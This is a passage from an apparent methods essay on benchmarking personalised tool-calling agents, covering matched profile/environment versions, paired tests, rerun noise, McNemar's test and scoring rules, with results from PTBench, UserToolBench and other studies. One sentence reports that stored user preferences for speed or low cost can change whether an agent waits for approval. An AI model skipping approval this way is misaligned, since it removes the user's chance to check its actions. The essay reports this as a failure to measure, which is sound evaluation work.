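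ToolSpectrum cannot supply these quantities. It has no set with neither a profile nor an environment. Some later benchmarks do include this baseline; *AdaptArena*, for example, also runs its web agents with no profile. ToolSpectrum's scores also come from different requests, so the sign of the formula's result would not be meaningful. With GPT-4o's app scores, the result would be Y₀₀ − 1.29, which is negative whatever the missing score Y₀₀ is.

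### When the correct answer changes too

The ticket example scores all four versions against the same target. In ToolSpectrum, each item's reference call depends on the information the agent has, so the target can differ between versions with the same request. Almost any ticket is acceptable when the agent has only the request, but only a cheap train seat is acceptable when it also has information about a tight budget and a thunderstorm. A difference in accuracy between versions therefore reflects both the effect of the added information and the difficulty of the new target.

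The table compares the agent from the example with one that ignores both inputs and makes the same call in all four versions. All the numbers are invented.

| Information given | Agent that uses it, common target | Agent that ignores it, common target | Agent that ignores it, separate targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Profile only | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Environment only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
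| Both | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Interaction | −0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |

With separate targets, the score of the agent that ignores everything drops from 0.70 to 0.30. Its behaviour stays the same, but its usual call is right less often as the targets become more specific. The drop makes the agent appear to have trouble combining the inputs. Some of the fall in ToolSpectrum's app scores could have the same cause, especially if the combined set has many empty reference calls.

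Scoring every version against the same target removes this problem but makes the individual scores harder to interpret. An agent that is told only the budget will miss the target whenever the right choice depends on the storm, so only the differences between versions are meaningful. Designers can also record what the agent chose, such as how often it booked the train, without scoring whether the choice was correct.

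### Varying the two inputs in practice

Some later benchmarks change the user and the environment separately, though none of those described here runs all four versions on tool calls. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, starts every task from the same environment and activity history. To change the environment, its designers alter the data in an app, for example by marking an item as out of stock. To change a preference, they add events to the history, adjust the app's records to match, and update the profile used by the simulated user and the judges. If they changed only the history, the app's records could contradict it, and an agent might fail because of the contradiction.

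Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested how shopping agents choose between two products, altering the web pages before the agents saw them. Being cheaper made OpenAI's o3 about 15 percentage points more likely to choose a product in ordinary pairs, but 83 points more likely in pairs with equal customer ratings. Differences in ratings had apparently masked most of the effect of price in the unmatched pairs, although the second test also used different products. When the researchers kept the rating-matched pairs and made the prices equal, the preference for the originally cheaper product largely disappeared across the 17 models. The agents had therefore been responding to the price itself and not to some other quality of cheap products.

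Cherep and colleagues then gave six of the models a short user profile, such as a sentence saying the user is on a tight budget. When the profile described someone who values expert recommendations, the agents chose the product with an expert endorsement almost every time and mostly disregarded price and ratings. When it described someone who distrusts experts, the endorsement had almost no effect. This is an interaction between profile and environment, because the effect of the same endorsement depends on the user profile.

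An agent that lets one factor dominate has not necessarily made a mistake, because to some extent that is also what the user wants. Cherep and colleagues are more concerned by how abrupt the change is. A single sentence was enough to trigger it, and the agents accepted whatever trade-offs followed. A person who values expert advice would presumably still object to paying far too much for a poorly rated product.

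### When the profile and the environment conflict

Cheng and colleagues also write that models often favour either the profile or the environment over the other. Their scores cannot confirm this, because a wrong app lowers the score by the same amount whichever factor led the agent to choose it. A test case in which the profile favours one call and the environment favours another, called a conflict item, can confirm it because the agent's choice shows which one it followed.

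Suppose a traveller always flies, according to her profile, but there is a thunderstorm. Booking a flight follows the profile, and booking a train follows the environment. The choice shows which input the agent prioritises only if it can use each one by itself, so the test also needs versions with a single input. In an invented set of 100 such items, there might be 80 where the agent books the flight when it has only the profile and the train when it has only the environment. If it books 56 trains, 16 flights and 8 other things when it has both inputs for those 80 items, it leans towards the environment. The other 20 items are weak evidence of its priorities, because it may have been unable to use one of the inputs.

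It makes sense for an agent to give the environment priority over the user's profile in a thunderstorm, but less so in light drizzle. A good test therefore needs both cases where the environment should take priority and cases where the profile should. If there are equal numbers of each, an agent that always gives priority to the same input will be right only half the time.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of this kind, although it tests written replies, not tool calls. Both halves of a pair have the same request and stated preference, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. The user's wristband has enough credit for anything in one half and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

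In the selection test, models choose from four ready-made replies. The table gives the share of cases in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the reply that follows the preference.

| | Preference fits the situation | Preference should give way |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the preference | 71.2% | 14.7% |
| Model does not have it | 32.5% | 2.2% |

Providing the preference raised its use by 38.7 points where it fitted and by 12.5 points where it did not. The interaction is the difference, 26.2 points. A positive value is good here because it means the preference had more influence where it fitted. The figures record which reply the model chose, and the replies are the same in both situations, so the comparison is not affected by a change in what is being measured. The bottom row shows that in almost a third of the situations where the preference fitted, the model chose the reply that follows it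 without having been given the preference, so a match does not prove that the model used what it knew about the user.

When Lu and colleagues removed the situation but kept the preference, GPT-6 Astra followed the preference by default about 83% of the time. Unfavourable situations reduced the rate to 14.7%, so the model did take account of the circumstances in this test.

Models did much worse when they had to write their own answers. The eight models, all from 2026, used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs that could be scored, but both answers were appropriate in only 3.6% to 18.3%. Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, picked the right replies for the coffee drinker in the selection test, but when it wrote its own answer for the user with little credit, it advised skipping the urn and walking to another shop. Another language model scored the written answers and no one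 checked its scores by hand, so these rates are less certain than those from the selection test.

A tool call partly resembles both tests. Choosing an app from a list is like picking a ready-made reply, while writing a search term is more like composing an answer. If the same gap exists in tool use, an agent could choose the right app for the circumstances but fill in the parameters based on the preference alone, and a single score for the whole call would hide that difference.

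Results on conflict items also need to be read alongside results on cases without a conflict. Lu and colleagues tried a prompt that distinguishes between a preference being true and its being applicable. With this prompt, Claude Opus 5 followed the preference in 3.6% of the cases where it should give way, down from 11.5%, but it also followed the preference less often where it fitted, in 67.6% of cases instead of 76.4%. The gap between the two rates barely changed, from 64.9 to 64.0 percentage points. The model used preferences less often but was no better at distinguishing when they apply. A test with only conflict items would have shown a clear improvement.

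Conflicts can also arise within the profile. *SimGuide* (2026) describes a way to divide a user's record into separate contexts, each with its own priorities and constraints, and a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Its test tasks involve several of these contexts at once, with conflicting constraints. It argues that earlier personalisation benchmarks used one context per test case and so never required the agent to resolve a conflict.

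Sometimes the agent lacks the facts it needs to decide. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long-term interaction with users, includes conditional preferences, where the right decision depends on a fact that is in neither the request nor the stored preferences, such as who is coming along. The agent is supposed to notice what is missing and ask. In a four-version test, a question could likewise be the best response when the agent has the profile but not the environment, and a scorer that accepts only completed tool calls would count it as a failure.

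## Changing one fact about the user and watching the call

The four-version design measures the effect of a whole profile, but a profile can hold dozens of facts, and an agent may use only one of them. A paired test measures the effect of a single fact by running the agent twice with the same request, tools and environment, changing only that fact about the user. If the traveller's budget changes from tight to generous and the agent chooses a business-class ticket instead of economy, either the budget or chance caused the difference.

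### Sensitivity, invariance and rerun noise

Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the call changes when a relevant fact changes. Invariance is the share in which the call stays the same when an irrelevant fact changes, such as the traveller's taste in films. A good agent needs both, because an agent can get perfect invariance by never reading the profile, or perfect sensitivity by reacting to every detail.

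Both figures need a correction for noise. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so some calls would have changed anyway. The flip rate is the share of identical reruns in which the call changes although the input did not. Let D(A, B) be the share of pairs of runs whose calls differ when one run has profile A and the other has profile B. Subtracting the average flip rate for the two profiles gives

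Excess change = D(A, B) − ½ [D(A, A) + D(B, B)]

Suppose an agent books economy class in 90% of runs with the tight budget and 20% of runs with the generous one, and business class otherwise. Two runs with different budgets then produce different tickets 74% of the time. Two runs with the same budget differ 18% of the time if it is tight and 32% if it is generous, or 25% on average, so the excess change is 49 points. If the agent ignored the budget, the excess would be zero, because all its runs would follow the same odds. But the excess understates the shift, since the share of economy tickets fell by 70 points. Designers who can run each profile many times should compare those shares directly.

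The flip rate depends heavily on the settings. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 tasks, with the temperature, which controls randomness, at its usual default of 1.0. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1, but agreed less on the parameter values (0.69), especially on deliberately vague tasks (0.52). Requests in a personalisation test also leave things out on purpose, so their flip rates are probably closer to those of the vague tasks. Many of the differences were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals, so the designer has to decide beforehand which differences count as a changed call.

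Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness between reruns. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 ordinary tool-calling cases ten times on each of three models at this setting. Depending on the model, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the cases had both right and wrong results across the ten runs. The researchers also made harmless changes to the prompts, such as adding a general instruction to use the tools. These changes hardly affected total scores, but they did change which cases passed.

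Chen and colleagues report that rewording had 11 to 58 times the effect of rerunning. That ratio exaggerates the gap because it compares the spread of single cases with the spread of whole-test scores. Converted to a common unit, their figures imply that the verdict typically differed in about 1% to 3.5% of cases between two wordings and in 0.1% to 1.2% between two reruns. For one of the three models, the two kinds of noise were about equal. Changing a fact in a profile also changes its wording, so a careful designer adds control pairs in which both profiles describe the same user in different words.

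If a language model judges the results, its inconsistency adds to the noise. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the judge scored the same recorded runs of GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 three times, and their success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. Rerunning the agents produced about as much variation.

Even a very high figure is hard to interpret without a flip rate. In *WebRider* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out 768 requests on live websites, each under five or six user policies, such as hunting for deals or checking the seller's reputation first. The two main versions of the agent produced more than one sequence of actions for 96.5% and 97.9% of the requests. But a request counts even if only one of its five or six runs differs, and Li and colleagues expect a fresh run to differ because the sites change. The result switched between pass and fail in about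 15% of the pairs of policies, and some of those switches would presumably also occur between identical reruns.

### Getting both calls right

An agent is much less likely to pass by guessing if it has to be right for both users in a pair. If three shopping platforms are equally likely to be the right one, a random guess is right one time in three, and two independent guesses are both right one time in nine.

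The stricter rule also exposes agents that always open the same platform. Such an agent would get a third of single items right, but it can never be right for both users when they need different platforms. The table compares four imaginary agents on such pairs.

| Agent | Call changes when the fact changes | Call changes on identical rerun | Excess change | Both calls right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
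| Guesses at random | 67% | 67% | 0 | 11% |
| Always opens the same platform | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Applies the fact correctly | 100% | 0% | 100 | 100% |
| Applies the fact the wrong way round | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0% |

The guesser would look fairly sensitive if nobody measured its flip rate. The last agent, which sends thrifty shoppers to the expensive platform and wealthy ones to the cheap one, has perfect sensitivity and is always wrong. A changed call shows only that the fact had an influence. To tell whether the influence was good, the designer needs a reference call for each user. Each pair then depends on two references, which makes pair scoring more vulnerable to bad ones. If 10% of references are wrong, independently of one another, 19% of pairs contain at least one error.

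A test can also score the choice that depends on the user separately from the rest of the call. In *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse* (2026), a service that is unavailable under one profile becomes the cheapest permitted option under another. The study scores the choice of service separately from the complete call, which also needs an unrelated offer and a reservation number. An agent could choose the right service for the new profile and still fail on the reservation number, which would be a capability error.

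That study changes the model's internal state as well as the profile. One edit to the internal state made the model select a different service, but when asked separately whether that service was eligible, the model still answered "false". A model can therefore switch services even when its answer about eligibility, which would justify the switch, stays the same.

### Testing whether a difference is real

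McNemar's test checks whether a difference between two paired success rates could be due to chance. Suppose a designer runs 40 ticket requests twice, once with the traveller's budget in the profile and once without it. A run counts as right only if the agent books the ticket that suits the budget. The results, again invented, are as follows.

| | Right without the budget | Wrong without the budget |
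|---|---|---|
| Right with the budget | 11 | 10 |
| Wrong with the budget | 2 | 17 |

The agent gets 21 requests right with the budget and 13 without it. The 28 requests with the same result both times say nothing about which condition is better, so the test uses only the 12 that changed. If the budget made no difference, each of those would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, is

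p = 2 × (66 + 12 + 1) / 2¹² ≈ 0.039

where 66, 12 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get 10, 11 and 12 heads in 12 tosses. By the usual standard of 0.05, the improvement is unlikely to be chance. A test that treated the two runs as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.07, because it would throw away the pairing. Rerun noise needs no separate subtraction here, since it adds changes in both directions equally.

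Li and colleagues used this test in a side experiment with 120 shopping-style cases, in which Gemini 3.5 Flash had to find the right item among eight. It found none with the request alone and 18 with the user's profile and history. All 18 changes went the same way, so p = 2 / 2¹⁸, or about 0.000008. The profile and history almost certainly made a difference, but the model with them still did hardly better than random guessing, which would find about 15 of the 120 items. The score of zero without them is far below chance, which suggests that something other than missing information went wrong in that condition.

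### Removing facts: the PTBench experiments

Removing information is the simplest way to change a profile. Huang and colleagues did this in 2025 with PTBench's user records, which combine basic facts, such as age and occupation, with a history of past actions. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on complete records, on records missing one of these two parts, and on no user information. They then tested each copy on the kind of record it had trained on. The table gives the share of test items each copy got right.

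| Information in training and test | Users seen in training | New users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts and history | 27.0% | 26.6% | 26.8% |
| Basic facts only | 25.3% | 24.6% | 24.9% |
| History only | 24.3% | 9.7% | 16.1% |
| Neither | 7.8% | 5.9% | 6.7% |

Without basic facts (third row), accuracy fell to 9.7% for new users but stayed at 24.3% for users from the training data. The most likely reason is that the model had memorised details such as addresses during training, and the history may have been distinctive enough for it to match them to the right user. When the history was missing too, nothing identified the user, and accuracy collapsed for both groups. An average over all users would have hidden the difference between the groups. The evidence on new users is limited, because their 609 test items come from only six people.

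Retraining shows how well a model can do the task if it never has certain information, but not whether an existing agent relies on that information. To test reliance, the designer has to keep the model unchanged and remove the information only at test time. Huang and colleagues did this in their next experiment, giving reduced records to the model they had trained on complete ones. In a third experiment, they gave complete records to the models trained on reduced ones. In both experiments, missing history hurt the choice of platform, and missing basic facts hurt the tool call itself.

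Together, the experiments suggest that a model can do most of the task without the user's history, but comes to depend on the history if trained with it. The model trained without it scored only about two points lower overall, apparently because it had learned to rely on basic facts. The model trained with it chose platforms poorly when the history was removed, though part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar format, since the model had never seen a record without a history. The two-point loss amounts to 20 of 1,083 items and could be noise. Testing that requires knowing how many items changed in each direction, which can't be worked out from the totals.

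The same comparison can be run in reverse, by adding a profile where the agent had none. *PersonaCUABench* has four simulated users ask for each of 74 computer tasks. It reran GPT-6 Astra on all 296 task-user combinations with the same opening requests, but added the user's profile. The agent's answers became longer for expert users and shorter for older ones, so the profile apparently had some influence. Completion of information tasks nevertheless fell by 2.7 points. Completion of action tasks rose by 2.8 points, a net gain of about four runs in 144, which is within the range of chance. These scores measure whether the agent completed the original task, so an answer that met the same requirements but suited the user better would not have raised them.

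### Swapping one fact for another

Deleting a fact from the profile can fail to reveal that the agent uses it. If an agent books economy class by default, deleting the line about a tight budget changes nothing, and the agent appears to ignore budgets. Changing the line to a generous budget might lead it to book business class, which would show that it does use the budget. Deletion also leaves the agent with less information, and that alone may lead it to change its call or ask a question. Swapping one fact for another keeps the amount of information constant and tests whether the content of the fact affects the call.

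Changing one fact about a user can make the profile odd, because facts about people are related. If a designer raises the income of the unemployed man who orders toner and leaves the rest of his profile alone, the agent may respond to the unusual combination. If the designer gives him a job as well, two facts have changed. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026), a study of research assistants, uses a language model to write such pairs. The two versions may differ on only one dimension, and the contrast must be strong but plausible. The model may not introduce a new goal, or a new budget unless budget is being tested.

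Cherep and colleagues used swaps to test how the environment and the user affect a model's choices. They had 17 models from 2024 and 2025 choose between two products. The main experiment had 1,500 trials per model: 50 product pairs, ten persuasive messages such as a "best seller" label, and three versions of each (no message, a message on one product, or a message on the other). Thirty people faced the same choices. A message made people about 10 percentage points more likely to pick a product, compared with 31 points for GPT-4o and 8 for o3. When prices and ratings were equal, leaving little else to separate the products, the effect grew to 62 points for GPT-4o and 48 for o3.

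The experiments also include a simple test of invariance, because the order in which an agent sees two products should not affect which it buys. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 points more likely to choose the product it saw first, and it barely responded to price, ratings or messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second product by 35 points. An agent like GPT-4.1 Nano would look stable in any paired test that kept the products in the same order. Designers should therefore run each pair in both orders, and should also vary the order of tools in a prompt.

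Cherep and colleagues wrote their one-sentence user profiles as four pairs of opposites. In one pair, the user is either on a tight budget or willing to pay more for a better product. The other three pairs concern customer ratings, expert advice, and price and ratings together. The agents followed the stated priority closely, and they also gave more weight to price when the profile played down ratings.

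The agents are highly sensitive to these sentences, but the test is easy. Each sentence describes an attribute that the product pages also display, so the agent only has to match the two. In PTBench, by contrast, the agent has to infer from a few past purchases that a user is careful with money. The shopping experiments also have no reference answers, so they show that an agent given the budget sentence favoured the cheaper product, but not whether the saving was worth a lower rating.

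### Facts that should make no difference

Real profiles are full of details that have nothing to do with the request at hand. Ji, Sun and Lu (2026), in *Beyond Preference Following*, tested whether such details disturb a model, using 64 tasks in which the model rewrites a text. None of the tasks involves tools. The researchers paired each task with four preferences, one for each way a preference can relate to a request: it fits, it competes with a softer goal, it contradicts a firm requirement, or it is irrelevant. Each of the 256 cases came in four versions:

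- no profile
- only the preference under test
- that preference and the user's other writing preferences
- all of these and irrelevant personal details

Every version adds something to the one before, so comparing neighbours isolates each addition.

When irrelevant details were added in cases where the preference competed with a softer goal, 28 of the 170 paired results (16.5%) changed. Fourteen successes became failures and 14 failures became successes, so the three models, all from 2026, met the requirements and the preference 74.7% of the time both with and without the details. McNemar's test would not detect these changes, because it tests only whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other, whereas invariance depends on the total number of changes.

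It is unknown how much of that figure the irrelevant details caused, because Ji and colleagues collected only one response per input, at temperature 0, and so had no flip rate to subtract. The tool-calling cases that Chen and colleagues repeated at temperature 0 changed far less often, but those had exact answers. A rewritten text can vary more, and another model judged the results.

The version with no profile helps explain some failures. In 21 responses, the model followed a preference that contradicted a firm requirement, for example by paraphrasing quotations that had to be word for word. Nineteen of these came from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two from Gemini 3.5 Flash and none from GPT-5.6 Luna. In all 21 cases, the same model had met the requirements when it had no profile. This suggests that the preference caused the failures, though Ji and colleagues rightly say that following a preference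 and failing the task in the same response does not prove it.

Changing a fact about the user can also affect unrelated choices. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, studied this in models that simulate users, not in agents that serve them. They changed a simulated user's attitude to risk and checked whether an unrelated choice changed, such as the choice between a bright orange and a dull grey phone case. They also checked that a user described as more willing to take risks made riskier decisions where risk mattered, since a model that ignored the description would pass the first test.

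For five open models, Ren and colleagues read the exact probability of each answer, which removes sampling noise. They counted a case as unstable if switching the user's attitude to risk, or another trait, moved the probability of the unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points. When the description gave the user a definite taste, such as muted colours, at most 3.6% of 477 cases were unstable. When it said that the user had no preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% were unstable, depending on the model. They call this difference the neutrality gap. The odds for a user without a preference need not be even, but they should not depend on the user's attitude to risk.

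The models generally understood the instruction. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B correctly reported that the user had no colour preference at least 97% of the time, but their choices still shifted. The effect can distort an experiment. In simulated investment decisions, risk-seeking users chose the more volatile of two funds more often, by an average of 95 points when that fund had a brightly coloured brochure and 69.5 points when it had a muted one, although the effect came mainly from three of the five models. Blocking the model's access to the trait description while it compared the options removed most of the spillover, but it also weakened the responses that the trait should affect.

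This matters for benchmarks with simulated users, because a designer who changes one trait may unintentionally change others. Whether the same gap exists when an agent acts for a user is a separate question. A simulated user with a definite taste has something to follow, while "no preference" leaves the choice open to other influences. An agent filling in an optional parameter often faces a similarly open choice.

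Work on agents with long-term memory suggests that something similar happens in tool use. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether harmless but irrelevant preferences alter the parameters of calls that would otherwise be correct. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that agents made a fair number of faulty calls without any memories and substantially more with them. A user's preference for speed or low cost, for example, can change how an agent validates data or whether it waits for approval. Only the additional failures can count as personalisation errors, so the comparison needs a run without memories.

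## Scoring a personalised call

Matched sets and paired tests still need a rule for deciding whether each call is right. Benchmarks of personalised tool use mostly follow one of four rules. Some compare the whole call with the reference call. Some score the tool, the parameter names and the values separately. Others score only the parameters that should depend on the user, and others have a language model grade the result.

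### One order under four rules

*From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a scored food order. The user types only "Help me order a food delivery." The user's history shows that they prefer Western food, usually spend 20 to 30 yuan, and liked spicy dishes but are avoiding them for now because of a recent cold. The table lists six of the eight values in the agent's call. The reference call beside them is invented, because the paper scores the order against a list of requirements instead of a reference call.

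| Parameter | Agent's call | Reference call |
|---|---|---|
| Cuisine | Western | Western |
| Flavour | mild | mild |
| Restrictions | non-spicy, no seafood | non-spicy |
| Price | under 30 | 20–30 |
| Meal | lunch | lunch |
| Quantity | 1 | 1 |

The first four parameters depend on the user and the last two do not. The four rules give this order very different scores.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
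| Exact match of the whole call | wrong |
| Score by level | right tool, right parameter names, 4 of 6 values |
| User-dependent parameters only, compared word for word | 2 of 4 values |
| Published grading against the requirements | 3 of 3 requirements |

Neither the strictest nor the most lenient grade is entirely convincing. Exact matching rejects the order over a price limit that most people would accept. The published grading accepts "under 30" for a range of 20 to 30, although this would allow the agent to order a 10-yuan meal. It also does not check the ban on seafood, which is not among the listed requirements, so a user who likes fish would have reason to complain about an order that received full marks.

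*AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, offers exact matching and two looser settings. "Exact" requires the same tool name and arguments (the parameter values in the call). "Subset" requires every argument in the reference but allows extra ones, and "name" checks only the tool. The food order passes only under "name".

Subset matching suits ordinary calls, where an extra argument often does no harm. It is riskier in a personalisation test because many preferences are expressed through optional parameters. If the reference for a train booking contains only the origin, destination and date, an agent can add first class for a traveller on a tight budget and still pass.

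When a task needs several calls, the scorer also has to match each call to a reference call. Suppose the reference has one search for any train and one for a cheap train, and the agent makes both. Under subset matching, the cheap-train search satisfies either reference. A scorer that pairs calls one at a time might match it to "any train", leaving no valid match for "cheap train". *AuditKIT* avoids this by looking for the largest possible set of valid pairs.

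### PTBench's scores by level

In 2025, Huang and colleagues scored PTBench at several levels. The agent had to name a platform and then write the call. The table shows how they calculated each score and GPT-4-turbo's results on the 1,083 test items.

| Score | Calculation | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Format | readable outputs ÷ all items | 97.8% |
| Platform | outputs with the right platform ÷ all items | 54.8% |
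| Values from the request | correct values ÷ all values that come from the request | 81.2% |
| Values from the profile | correct values ÷ all values that come from the profile | 68.3% |
| Tool name | items with the right tool ÷ all items | 91.8% |
| Parameter names | items with the right parameters ÷ all items | 77.1% |
| Parameter values | items with the right values ÷ all items | 35.2% |
| Whole call | fully correct items ÷ all items | 18.5% |

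The scores for request values and profile values are calculated per value, and the others per test item, so a model can get most values right and still get most calls wrong. If a call needs two values from each source and errors are independent, GPT-4-turbo would get all four right only about 31% of the time (0.812² × 0.683²).

The whole-call score is lower still because the platform must also be right. If GPT-4-turbo's success at choosing the platform were independent of its success at filling in the values, it would get both right in 0.548 × 0.352, or about 19%, of cases. The actual figure is 18.5%, so its errors in the two parts seem to have been largely independent.

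A whole-call score would have hidden both this and differences between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right platform more often than GPT-4-turbo (58.3%) but named the right tool in only 71.1% of items, so it got 13.7% of whole calls right. The whole-call score alone would make it seem worse at personalisation, although it was better at choosing the platform, which depends most directly on the user's preferences.

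Huang and colleagues conclude that inferring values from a profile is harder than taking them from the request, since every model scored lower overall on profile values. The comparison is confounded because the two kinds of value fill different parameters. Among the 474 items from users who also appear in the training data, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-max scored slightly higher on profile values (63.2% against 61.1% for DeepSeek-R1). Among the 609 items from the other six users, both scored more than ten points lower on profile values. Neither model had trained on PTBench, so the difference between the two groups probably comes from the items.

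In PTBench's account-registration example, the reference call sets the preferred language to French. This value is debatable because the user did not mention a language and the schema does not require one. An agent that omits the language would still do everything the user asked, but it would apparently fail under whole-call scoring.

### Answers the scorer cannot read

PTBench required answers in a fixed format with no other text. Platform accuracy is calculated over all items, so an answer the scorer could not parse counted as a wrong platform even if the agent had understood the user. This mattered little for GPT-4-turbo, but the scorer could not parse 18% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 23% of Qwen-max's.

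Dividing platform accuracy by format accuracy gives the share of readable answers with the right platform. Huang and colleagues do not report this figure. The last two columns below are new calculations from their published scores and assume that an unreadable answer never received credit for its platform.

| Model | Readable | Right platform, all items | Right platform, readable answers | Possible range if all answers had been readable |
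|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.978 | 0.548 | 0.561 | 0.548–0.571 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.969 | 0.583 | 0.601 | 0.583–0.614 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.820 | 0.482 | 0.588 | 0.482–0.662 |
| Qwen-max | 0.769 | 0.495 | 0.643 | 0.495–0.725 |
| Watt-tool-8B | 0.375 | 0.228 | 0.608 | 0.228–0.853 |

Counting only readable answers raises DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.482 to 0.588 and GPT-4-turbo's from 0.548 to 0.561, which puts DeepSeek-R1 ahead of GPT-4-turbo. Qwen-max moves into first place among these five models. The published platform scores therefore partly measured how well the models followed formatting instructions.

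The recalculated scores have a selection effect because they cover only readable answers, which are not a random sample. A model may break the required format mainly on long or complicated requests, and would then be scored mostly on easier ones. For example, Watt-tool-8B, a small model trained for tool calls, appears to beat GPT-4-turbo at recognising preferences, but its score covers only the 37% of items where it produced a readable answer.

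The last column gives the lower and upper limits, calculated by counting every unreadable answer as a wrong choice of platform and then as a right one. DeepSeek-R1's range contains all of GPT-4-turbo's, so we cannot tell from these results which model was better at choosing the user's preferred platform. A fairer comparison would use only the items on which both models gave readable answers, or have someone check the unreadable ones by hand.

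Software can also recover some of these answers automatically. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), which studies agents that learn which tools a user favours, searches an unreadable answer for a tool name and uses a default if it finds none. The fallback was needed in at most about 0.5% of calls, but the study's prompts require much simpler answers than PTBench's complete calls. A default can also be right by luck, so a benchmark that uses one should report how often it does so.

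### Scoring only what depends on the user

In the food order, an agent that ignored the user could still get the meal and the quantity right. If it asked for spicy Chinese food at any price with no restrictions, it would score 2 out of 6 on all the values but 0 out of 4 on those that depend on the user. The more neutral parameters a call has, the more averaging over all of them inflates the score of an agent that never looks at the history.

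Song and colleagues' benchmark, IBA-Bench, is meant to avoid this. In 2,280 of its 6,962 tasks, the agent has to fill in the parameters of a call. The evaluator scores each parameter that should reflect the user as 1 or 0 and averages the scores, leaving out parameters that the task fixes or that only make the call valid. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the score is an average over every required parameter. The agent that ignores the user could score 0% under the first description and 33% under the second.

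The published food order follows the narrower rule, though it is scored by requirement rather than by parameter. One requirement, to avoid spicy food, covers both the flavour and the restrictions. Combining them is sensible because an agent shouldn't lose two points for one misunderstanding, but it also explains how the seafood ban went unnoticed.

Leaving out the neutral parameters makes the score a better measure of personalisation but discards evidence about the cause of an error. For example, an agent that gets both the quantity and the cuisine wrong may have misunderstood the schema. Designers can keep this evidence by reporting a separate score for the neutral parameters, much as PTBench does for values from the request.

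### A hidden profile and two scores

UserToolBench, which Yin and colleagues published in August 2026, compares whole sequences of calls. It has 799 scored tasks for ten users, with 170 different tools in 36 sets. The reference sequence y\* and the agent's sequence ŷ come from different information:

y\* = f_ref(p, h, q, T)

ŷ = f_θ(h, q, T)

Here p is the user profile, h the interaction history, q the request and T the available tools. The agent does not receive p, so it cannot score points by copying a line from it such as "prefers budget hotels".

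Yin and colleagues checked preference-based values against both the profile and the history, but they do not report whether a person could infer those values from the history alone. The PTBench paper does not report this either.

Each answer is scored in two ways. One is exact accuracy, which for a single-tool task requires the right tool and all the required arguments that could depend on the request, the history or the user's preferences. Technical arguments, such as the number of results per page, do not count. A task with several tools also requires calling them in the reference order. When information is missing, the agent has to infer it from the history if possible and otherwise ask for it.

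Relaxed accuracy accepts valid, well-formed calls in any order that completes the task. The calls must also respect the explicit request and any constraints that the agent can recover unambiguously from the history, so the relaxed score already measures some personalisation.

The table shows the six general-purpose models, all from the first half of 2026.

| Model | Exact | Relaxed | Gap in points |
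|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.36% | 69.73% | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.49% | 72.55% | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 38.65% | 65.79% | 27.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 37.02% | 64.81% | 27.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.32% | 64.02% | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.98% | 67.71% | 35.7 |

The choice of score changes the ranking. GPT-5.4 comes third on relaxed accuracy and last on exact accuracy. The six models' scores are within 9 points of each other on relaxed accuracy but spread over 17 points on exact accuracy, so the models differ less in completing tasks than in reproducing the reference.

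### What the gap measures

Yin and colleagues interpret the gap mainly as a failure of personalisation: the agents complete the task in a generally plausible way that does not fit the user. By their own caveat about exact matching, though, some of these answers may suit the user just as well as the reference. If every exact match also passes the relaxed test, the gap is the sum of two parts:

Relaxed − Exact = (share of answers that complete the task but do not suit the user) + (share that suit the user but differ from the reference)

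Only the first part consists of personalisation errors. The published scores give the total, and nothing in them shows how to divide it.

The order of calls explains some of the gap between exact and relaxed accuracy in tasks with several tools, but not in tasks with one. On single-tool tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 40.2% exact and 79.8% relaxed, a larger gap than its overall one. GLM-5 scored 70.6% and 87.9%. The remaining differences must lie mostly in the choice of tool and arguments, which may reflect the user's preferences or may be arbitrary. A model can also do well on exact matching because it tends to make the same choices as the model that generated the references.

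To show that most mismatches are substantial, Yin and colleagues labelled seven models' failures by type and graded how serious the deviations were. Slight deviations, where the agent chose the right type of tool but departed a little from the best decision, accounted for 0.3% to 2.1%, depending on the model, and major ones for 28.8% to 65.5%. But a "substantially different tool path" counts as major, and deviations are measured against the same single reference, so a good alternative route could count as a major deviation.

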